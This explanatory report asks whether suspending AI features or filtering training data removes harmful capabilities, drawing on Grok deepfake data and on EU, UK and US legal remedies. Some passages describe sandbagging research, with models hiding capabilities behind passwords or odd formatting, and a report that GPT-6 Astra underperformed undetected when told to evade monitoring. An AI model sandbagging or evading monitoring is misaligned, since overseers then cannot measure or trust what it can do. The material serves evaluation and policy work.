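A search tool can restore what filtering removed, if the information is online. Suspending search is more useful for a filtered model than for an ordinary one, because the filtered model may depend on search for the knowledge its developer left out. Users could still paste in the text themselves.

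O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that such a model may offer limited extra help, because a person could use the search tool directly. That is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so if the model can find thirty papers, work out which ones matter and explain them to someone who couldn't have read them.

Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using hazardous text in the prompt, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining and supplied text together. The models' remaining ability to use supplied text can be useful to a company that hosts its own model. It could train a single filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for approved scientists.

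### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class and reports that Moonshot planned to publish its weights.

Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. The omission took away only 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point improvement.

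The omission may have done more than this comparison suggests. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and if those were the hardest attacks, losing them could matter a great deal. But the score describes the model as Moonshot released it, and someone who retrains a downloaded copy on the missing material might recover some of the difference.

The effect was probably modest because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can explain why a program crashes has already learned much of what it needs to make one crash on purpose. To remove that ability, Moonshot would have had to leave out much of the material that makes the model useful to programmers. Leaving out documents works better for isolated facts, such as the year an organization was founded, because a model can't work those out from general knowledge.

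O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge of precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not for propensities such as writing toxic text, which require no special information. Hacking seems to fall in between, because it involves some precise facts, such as how a particular attack tool works, and a lot of general skill.

Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a model while keeping most of its addition and subtraction, but the model was very small and had learned each operation from examples. A model that can reason through a long problem could multiply by adding repeatedly, even if its developer had removed every multiplication table from the training data. As models get better at reasoning, leaving out the examples may protect less against skills of this kind, even though Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical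 knowledge became more effective as models got larger.

### Erasing concepts from image models

Researchers have found a similar weakness when they try to remove a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, from an image generator. Gandikota and colleagues' *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes further training that steers the generator away from a concept when a prompt names it. Pham and colleagues' *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) examined several erasure methods and found that none had fully removed its target. Specially constructed inputs could bring the erased concepts back without any change to the weights.

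An image model may also be able to draw things that were not in its training data. A model trained on pictures of horses and stripes, but not zebras, can probably draw a passable zebra. Erasing a celebrity's face from the weights would not stop photo edits like those people made with Grok, because the uploaded photo supplies the face, much as a search tool supplies a missing fact.

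## What does disabling a feature achieve if the capability remains, and how can outsiders check?

Disabling a feature can prevent a lot of harm even if the model keeps the capability. The benefit depends on how many people used the feature to cause harm, how often they succeeded, and how many of them carry on elsewhere. Outsiders can measure success rates, but they usually need the company's help to find out the other two.

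### Counting harmful outputs

A simple measure of exposure is the number of harmful outputs per day:

H = Σ n(r) × p(r)

Here r is an access route, n(r) is the number of harmful requests that people send through it each day, and p(r) is the share of those requests that succeed. The sum covers every route.

Suppose people can use a company's image model through a private app, an API and a bot that replies in public. The numbers in this example are fictional.

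| Access route | Harmful requests a day | Success rate | Harmful outputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply bot | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| App | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 |
| API | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| All routes | 12,200 | | 9,700 |

Closing the bot doesn't change the model's capability, but if the bot's users give up, it cuts harmful outputs by 82%, to 1,700 a day. If 30% of the bot's requests move to the app instead, the app receives 3,000 more requests a day and produces 2,400 more harmful outputs. The total is then 4,100, a cut of 58%. That is still fewer than the 4,850 that would remain if the company kept all three routes open and halved their success rates, which would also leave the model's capability unchanged.

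Closing a route can also increase the number of harmful outputs. If a share d of the bot's requests moves to the app, closing the bot changes the total number of harmful outputs by n(bot) × (d × p(app) − p(bot)). Suppose filters had reduced the bot's success rate to 20%, while the app's was still 80%. Closing the bot would then increase the total if more than a quarter of its requests moved to the app. A company in that position should fix the app before closing the bot.

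The formula gives every output equal weight. A sexual deepfake posted under the victim's own photo probably does more damage than the same picture on a stranger's phone, so one could multiply each route's outputs by a severity weight. In the example, this would make closing the public bot look more valuable.

### High-volume harms and determined users

The sexualized pictures that Grok posted on X show that the volume of harm can change greatly while the model's abilities stay much the same. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Grok had been able to edit photos for months, but interest surged when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The reporters conservatively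 estimate that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualized pictures of women.

When X limited the account's image generation to paying users on January 8, the number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues, who do not give a figure. Data from AI Forensics show that verified users made 22% of the account's images before the limit and virtually all of them afterward. If verified users kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the number of images made through the account fell by roughly 78%. Some of the missing requests may have moved to Grok's app or website, which were still open to everyone.

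A cut of that size matters when each output has its own victim, because fewer pictures usually mean fewer people harmed. It also discourages people who were acting on impulse. CIR's *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British nonprofit, examined 1,625 image requests from one hour on January 7. More than half contained similar or repeated wording, and dozens were near-identical copies. Somebody who pastes in a ready-made prompt because a bot is right there may not bother to look for another tool. (CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, though, so its sample probably makes them look more alike than they were.)

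The same restrictions were a minor obstacle for determined users. On January 9, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok.

For some hazards, one success is enough. A fraudster may need to clone only one voice, and a criminal group may need only one working exploit. In the fictional example, someone using the API would have a 97% chance of succeeding within five independent attempts. Closing the bot removes most of the harmful outputs but doesn't change that figure. The company needs containment to stop such a person, because reducing the total number of harmful outputs does little to prevent a single success.

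### Where do people go when a service closes?

The 30% in the example is a guess, because nobody appears to have published a count of people who switched to another service after a company closed an AI feature. The closest evidence is about websites for sharing deepfakes and the models that make them.

MrDeepfakes, a large website for sexual deepfakes, shut down on May 5, 2025, after losing a service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets the publication of such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened on three other sites in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). For each site, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of activity in sections on other kinds of pornography that had closely followed the deepfake section's activity before the two events. They used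 this average to estimate how active the deepfake section would have been if the events hadn't happened.

Over the next 23 weeks, the deepfake section of one site received an average of 737 more posts a week than predicted. A second site's section for AI-generated images received 103 more. On the message board 4chan, a section where people mostly ask others to make sexual deepfakes received 3,294 more.

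Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved from one platform to another, but these increases seem too large to be explained by that alone. MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The first site alone gained more than five times that weekly number, and its increase began in mid-March, well before the closure. Growing interest in AI-generated images could have produced the same pattern, since the sections used for comparison were not devoted to them. If so, closing MrDeepfakes may have prevented some posts even though the total kept rising.

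Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading "nudifier" websites, which generate fake nudes from photos of people, received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. This suggests that closing MrDeepfakes did not reduce demand for the tools, although that site was mainly a place to share deepfakes and learn to make them, so even a successful closure might have had little effect on visits to generators.

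Models banned from one site can reappear on another. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 add-on models that imitated real people on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Civitai later banned deepfakes of real people, and about 5,000 such models then appeared on Hugging Face. If the two counts cover the same kind of model, roughly 15% moved there, and others may have moved elsewhere. The share of users who moved could be quite different, because one popular model can serve thousands of people.

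Deleted models often stay available. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed the same section of 4chan for 41 days from late January 2026. Nearly all the explicit models shared there came from a single archive site. Of those models, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

Someone who loses access to an app may not need to learn how to use such a model. On 4chan, people post a photo and wait for a volunteer with the right software and hardware to make the picture. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 sexual images and videos, of which the most prolific volunteer had made 780, about 3%. A small number of skilled people can therefore replace a closed feature for many unskilled ones, though they take longer and may ignore a request. The study began shortly after X restricted Grok, but it does not show whether any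 requesters had come from there. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes deepfake communities as highly mobile and says that many members of a banned Reddit forum had earlier moved to MrDeepfakes.

Outside AI, researchers have better data on the illegal trade in denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of the 48 largest websites selling these attacks, about half of those in operation. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but for only about six weeks at most. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect on the number of attacks.

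This suggests that the share of people who move can start low and grow as they find alternatives. A two-week suspension might prevent a larger share of harmful outputs than a six-month one, although the six-month one would probably prevent more in total. The comparison is loose because the police also arrested operators and set up fake attack services to frighten customers, which an AI company wouldn't do. Vu and colleagues could follow visitors because the seized addresses led to a page that recorded traffic. An AI company could similarly count how many accounts that had sent harmful requests to a closed feature later sent similar ones to its app.

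### A test that outsiders can run

An outsider can check a company's claim that it has "disabled" something by testing, in five steps, whether people can still cause the harm.

| Step | What the result would show | Company's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| List the access routes | Where the hazard might remain | Needed only for private contracts and internal routes |
| Send the same prompts to each route before and after | One success afterward disproves containment, while a lower success rate suggests a partial effect | Not needed for public routes |
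| Supply an equivalent of the missing tool | A success shows that the model can still do its part of the task | Not needed if there is an API or a download |
| Repeat the attempts with different wording | How high the true success rate could still be | Needed if the company limits or bans testers |
| Ask whether the weights changed | Unchanged weights mean the model has kept its capability, while changed weights leave the question open | Needed unless the weights are public |

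The second step requires a baseline from before the suspension. AI Forensics could compare Grok's pictures over time because it had collected some before X acted, whereas Reuters ran its first round only as the wider restrictions were beginning. A tester without a baseline can instead compare against a route the company says it hasn't changed. Sending some harmless prompts also helps. If only the harmful prompts fail, a filter or refusal is probably the cause, but if everything fails, the whole service may be down.

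AI developers follow similar practices in their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends using the same prompting methods for every model in a comparison, running tests several times with varied prompts, and checking whether a low score reflects a refusal rather than a lack of ability.

Giving a model tools can greatly improve its results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common type of software flaw. The model at first succeeded in 5% of cases. When other researchers gave the same model new "scaffolding", software that organizes its work and gives it tools, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them with several attempts. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated the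 model.

The replacement should match the disabled feature as closely as possible. If a company suspends browsing, a tester could connect another search program through the API and compare the success rate with the rate before the suspension. The tester should also run the search program without the model. If the program finds a private address by itself, the model's success with it provides very little evidence of the model's own ability.

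A short run of failures is also weak evidence. By the same calculation as for OpenAI's voice classifier, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% after 200 straight failures. For the public bot in the fictional example, that would mean up to 150 harmful outputs a day. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and real users also try prompts that the tester didn't think of.

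It is hard for outsiders to check the company's answer about the weights of a hosted model. Seedance 2.0's unchanged name, for example, doesn't prove that its weights are unchanged. If a model is downloadable, anyone can compare the files.

Private individuals cannot lawfully run some tests. Reuters could test for sexualized pictures with photos of consenting colleagues, but a tester who asks for child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if the request succeeds. Testing for such material requires legal permission or a harmless substitute.

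Even a perfect test measures only p(r). To calculate total harm, outsiders also need n(r), the number of harmful requests, which they can sometimes estimate for a public bot but not for a private app. Conger and colleagues could count Grok's public images only because an analytics company collects posts on X. CIR had to use short samples because X restricts how much data outsiders can collect through its API. For private routes, the company would have to publish the number of harmful requests it detected and estimate how many it missed.

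### Why failed attempts do not prove absence

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argue that evaluations can establish the least a model can do, but not the most. A model that fails a test may be able to pass with different prompts, tools or training, and testers have no established method for determining when it has reached its limit.

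Their argument allows an important exception for deliberate misuse. To judge that risk, testers need to know only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. If testers are better than attackers at drawing out harmful capabilities and still can't do it, the risk is low for now. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current evaluations don't meet that standard. Testers find it especially hard to outdo attackers when the weights are public, because attackers can then use the same methods and have unlimited time.

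A test's failure to find a capability is evidence that the capability is absent, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test detects capabilities that are present. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model still has some capability. If the test would detect it 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If the test would detect it 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 44%. Researchers have tried to measure this detection rate by hiding capabilities on purpose.

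### Experiments with hidden capabilities

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password. The training data paired each problem with a strong model's answer when the prompt included the password and with a much weaker model's answer when it didn't. The trained models could solve the problems but seemed incompetent to anyone who didn't know the password.

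They distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the capability itself. For example, asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. A tester who doesn't know the prompt that works won't see the capability.

The researchers locked models' capabilities in computer programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explanations of programming errors, and a small artificial task. They tried to recover these capabilities through further training, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, training on one good example was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training in one subject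 often unlocked others, even when their passwords were different.

Recovery depended on good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance improved but often stayed well below its level with the password. Without examples, the researchers could still train the model by rewarding correct answers. This worked for programming but went poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward. Testers may therefore be unable to find out whether a model can solve problems that they can't solve themselves.

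These models may have been unusually easy to unlock. In the artificial task, models that had learned to hide the capability from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned to hide it later. The experiment also doesn't show how well clever prompting works, because the researchers made no special effort to protect the models against it.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made the test more realistic by asking people to find the locked models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams over sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability. One team prepared five models, two of which hid capabilities, and the other team had to work out which ones did.

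In the first phase, the testers could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. After 160 hours of work, they had correctly classified one of the five models. They suspected all three honest models and were confident that only one model, Cedar, should be released. Cedar was one of the two that hid capabilities. It had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine.

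The testers then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models on a few examples. They caught Cedar this time and cleared one honest model, but still got only two of the five right. Five models and one team of testers are too few to establish how often such methods succeed, but the results show that skilled people with access to the weights can be confidently wrong.

The second locked model, Oak, performed poorly on hacking puzzles only when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation. Its full ability returned when the tester indented the text by two spaces instead. A tester who reconnected a disabled tool in the standard way would therefore have underestimated Oak because of the indentation.

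Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of both locked models. The testers didn't have time to try this on the hacking puzzles, which is probably why they missed Oak. Some honest models also improved after such training, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding something. But whether it was hiding something may not matter much when judging a company's claim to have removed a capability. If one example brings the capability back, anyone who can train the model can easily restore it.

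Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could create such a model by accident, through a shallow attempt at unlearning. That fits the retraining tests in which supposedly removed knowledge returned. To check for this, outsiders need the weights or a service that lets them train the company's model. Many companies offer neither for their strongest models.

Some current models can also underperform undetected when told to. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this in tests where researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra is less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. When someone checks a suspended feature and an attempt fails, a filter or a missing tool is still a more likely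 reason than deliberate underperformance, and much easier to test for.

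## Do legal orders reach the feature, the product or the model?

Most legal orders reach a product, because laws on AI mainly regulate what companies offer to the public. Some reach the model itself. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete trained models, and in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take two models offline. But a company can keep the weights of a model it withdraws, and can usually train another if it has to delete one.

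### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. According to *Recital 97*, lawmakers distinguished the two to provide legal certainty. The Service Desk explains that an AI agent with a model and an interface will typically be an AI system, because an interface counts as part of a system. By the same reasoning, the ChatGPT app is a system, and the language model behind it is a general-purpose model.

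The act defines two ways to take a system off the market. A withdrawal keeps a system still in the supply chain from becoming available. A recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Deployers are people and organizations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Neither definition requires anyone to delete the model's weights. A company could recall a chatbot by disabling it for every customer and then use the same model in its next product.

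The Commission can also act on models themselves. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. It can also request safety measures if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may talk with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 101 of the act allows fines for providers that don't comply with a request.

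It isn't clear what recalling a model would involve, because the act defines recall and withdrawal only for systems. If a model runs only on its maker's machines, the Commission could presumably ask the company to stop serving it through every app and API. That would cut off far more access to the model than suspending a feature would, but the company would still have the weights. If the weights are public, the company could remove the official download but not the copies people already have.

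The European Commission may be better able than other outsiders to find out what a company has changed. Under an implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. With enough access, its experts might be able to tell a retrained model from an old one behind a new filter. The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

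### How the Code of Practice classifies risks

Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code's chapter on systemic risks, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), separates capabilities, propensities and affordances much as Sharkey and colleagues do.

| Source of risk | Examples in the Code | Does disconnecting a browser change it? |
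|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Hacking, long-term planning, using tools | No |
| Propensities | Making up information, discriminatory bias | Not directly |
| Affordances and other sources | Access to tools, release strategy, number of users, how easily people can remove safeguards | Yes, by removing access to a tool |

The Code lists two sources of risk involving tools: the ability to use them, which it calls a capability, and access to them, which it calls an affordance. Suspending browsing therefore changes the model's access to tools but not its ability to use them. The Code also lists release strategy as a source of risk, so publishing a model's weights can make the model riskier even without retraining.

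Companies that sign the Code agree to test a model with tools like those it will have in use, including in planned products, so a company that plans to sell a model with a browser can't rely only on tests without one. The testers also have to be at least as good at drawing out harmful abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. These rules address several of the reasons why a test that doesn't find a capability is poor evidence that the capability is gone.

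The Code requires companies to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies should also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Sexual deepfakes are not among the four, so they are included only if a company identifies them as a systemic risk.

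### What the EU's ban on "nudification" prohibits

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the AI Act to ban some AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The AI Act's new rules prohibit companies from supplying an AI system that makes realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Deployers may not use a system for this purpose either. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

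The ban does not cover a general image generator with good safeguards, even if its model could make the banned material without them. A provider breaks the rules if the system is intended to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The European Parliament and Council state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. Their examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters, limits on use and detection of abuse. Of these, only cleaning the data could keep a model from learning to make the prohibited images, and providers don't have to choose it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

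The table gives a plausible reading of how the ban applies to deepfakes of adults.

| Case | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| An app for undressing people in photos | Yes, unless it reliably establishes that the person shown has consented |
| A general image generator that reliably blocks such pictures | No |
| The same generator, if users can easily get around its filters by rewording a request | Probably, because rewording is not a significant technical modification |
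| A downloaded model that somebody has retrained to remove its safeguards | Probably not to the original provider, if the retraining counts as significant |
| A business that deliberately makes such pictures with a lawful generator | Yes, to the business |
| A private person who does the same at home | Apparently not, because the act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, though criminal law may apply |

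Some of these answers could change. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027.

A feature can matter under these rules even when the model stays the same. A system's "user-facing functionalities" are among the things that can make harmful pictures foreseeable. A button like the one X placed beside users' photos could therefore count against a provider, and removing it could help the provider comply. But removing the button would not be enough if users could still easily get the same pictures by typing a request.

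The ban is also narrower than some of X's own restrictions. It does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed adults that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. Many of the pictures Grok posted in January 2026 showed women in bikinis, so the ban would probably not have covered them, although X's new rule against revealing clothing did. The nudity and sexual acts that AI Forensics found people could get from Grok's own website and app are much closer to what the EU has prohibited. Reuters' successful prompts asked for neither nudity nor sexual acts, so they would not by themselves prove a violation.

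Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU to enforce the ban more broadly. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated pictures still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a person's biography or portrait.

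Shultz and colleagues argue that the ban should cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. A gateway site may not run any AI system itself, so a ban on supplying such systems may not reach it. Closing the site would make it less convenient to target a particular politician, but the tool it links to would still work.

### Which versions of Grok can regulators investigate?

European and British regulators were investigating Grok under laws on online platforms before the nudification ban took effect. The European Commission opened its investigation into X in January 2026. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* notes that the law can therefore reach an AI tool built into such a platform but not a separate nudification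 app.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The reports also treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks and minors' access to the platform, which overlooks a child who has never used X but appears in a photo that someone else uploads.

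Her argument seems strongest for the @Grok account and the chatbot inside X, and weaker for the standalone app. But X's "Edit Image" button sent users to the standalone website, which is a good reason to treat that site as related to X. If the Commission decides that only the versions on X count, X could comply by disconnecting Grok while xAI kept the same image model running elsewhere.

The amended AI Act gives the European Commission another way to reach both versions. The Commission can supervise AI systems embedded in very large platforms and, with some exceptions, systems built on a general-purpose model if companies in the same group made both the system and the model. The standalone app may well qualify, since xAI makes both the app and its models. For an embedded system, however, the Commission starts with the platform's own risk assessment, which is little help if the platform left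 the system out. The AI Office can still open its own investigation.

The Commission had not decided the Grok case by December 3, 2026, when Vergnolle published her article. She doubts that adding new prohibitions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The Grok case partly supports her view, because the Commission already had power over the public account that spread the pictures. But the Commission could not have used the Digital Services Act against a small nudification app with no connection to a covered platform.

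Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, faces a similar limit under the Online Safety Act. It opened an investigation into X in January 2026. In February it explained that the act does not cover chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, do not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom said it was therefore unable to investigate standalone Grok's creation of illegal images in this case. It was separately considering whether xAI had the age checks that the law requires for pornography.

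Suppose two people use Grok to make the same illegal picture of a woman. One asks the @Grok account, which posts the picture on X, and the other uses the standalone app and keeps the picture private. Ofcom's investigation into X could cover the first picture but not the second, even though the same model made both. This distinction makes some sense for a law about what people encounter online, because many more people will see the first picture, but less if the aim is to stop people from making such pictures.

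Ofcom (2026) published an update on the case in October. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), the regulator was then deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, and X had changed its systems in response. Ofcom said the rest of the investigation would focus on illegal content and how X handles complaints.

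### Orders to delete or withdraw a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached the model itself in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app with a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and used faces from their photos to train the technology, which it also sold to businesses. Everalbum had to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe faces) of users who had not consented, along with any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

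Everalbum had closed the Ever app in August 2020, before the settlement, so an order against the feature alone would have achieved nothing. Without an order covering the models, the company could have kept selling face recognition built on its users' photos.

The FTC did not forbid Everalbum to develop face recognition. The company continued under the name Paravision and said it had already released a new model trained without Ever users' data. The order therefore removed specific models but not the company's ability to make similar ones. That was reasonable, since the complaint was about how the company had obtained and used the photos, but the order did very little for anyone who objected to face recognition in general.

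In a 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, the FTC also restricted future use of face recognition. Rite Aid had used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system had wrongly flagged customers. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. It also had to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. This ban kept Rite Aid from replacing the deleted system with another, but it didn't stop other shops from using the technology.

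Deleting a general-purpose model would be a much harsher remedy. Everalbum lost software that recognized faces, but a company that had to delete a large language model would lose the model's ability to translate, write programs and answer questions along with the capability at issue. Training a replacement would be expensive, which gives regulators a reason to prefer filters or access limits when those can solve the problem.

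The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic covered two entire models but did not destroy them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. On June 12, the department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

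Taking a hosted model offline shuts off its app, its API and any wrappers that depend on it, so an order like this avoids the main weakness of suspending one feature. But Anthropic evidently kept the weights, since it brought both models back within three weeks. The government removed access for 19 days, and the public then got Fable 5 back with a stronger filter.

How much protection the withdrawal gave depends on the hazard. If only these two models could carry out a particular attack, the withdrawal may have nearly contained that threat while the order was in force, provided nobody had stolen the weights. It gave less protection against the software flaws found with the bypass that prompted the order, because the order did not cover Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws.

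### What Facebook deleted in 2021

Facebook chose to shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, after years of lawsuits and pressure from regulators. It would no longer automatically recognize people in photos and videos, and its owner, Meta, promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

A face template, like Everalbum's embeddings, is a set of numbers calculated from pictures of a person. When someone uploads a new photo, the software turns each face into numbers and compares them with the stored templates. Without the templates, the software can still analyze a face but has no stored identity to match it with.

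The New York Times reported at the time that Meta would keep DeepFace, the algorithm behind the system, and had not ruled out face recognition in future products. Meta deleted only the templates, whereas Everalbum had to delete its models and the embeddings of users who had not consented.

Deleting the templates still did more than switching off the feature alone would have. If Meta had kept them, an employee, a hacker or a government with access could have used them to identify people long after the feature had disappeared. Meta could presumably create new templates by running the software on photos still on Facebook, but this would take a deliberate decision and a lot of computation.

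In October 2024, Meta announced that it was testing face recognition again, this time to detect scam ads that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. It said it would delete the facial data after each comparison.
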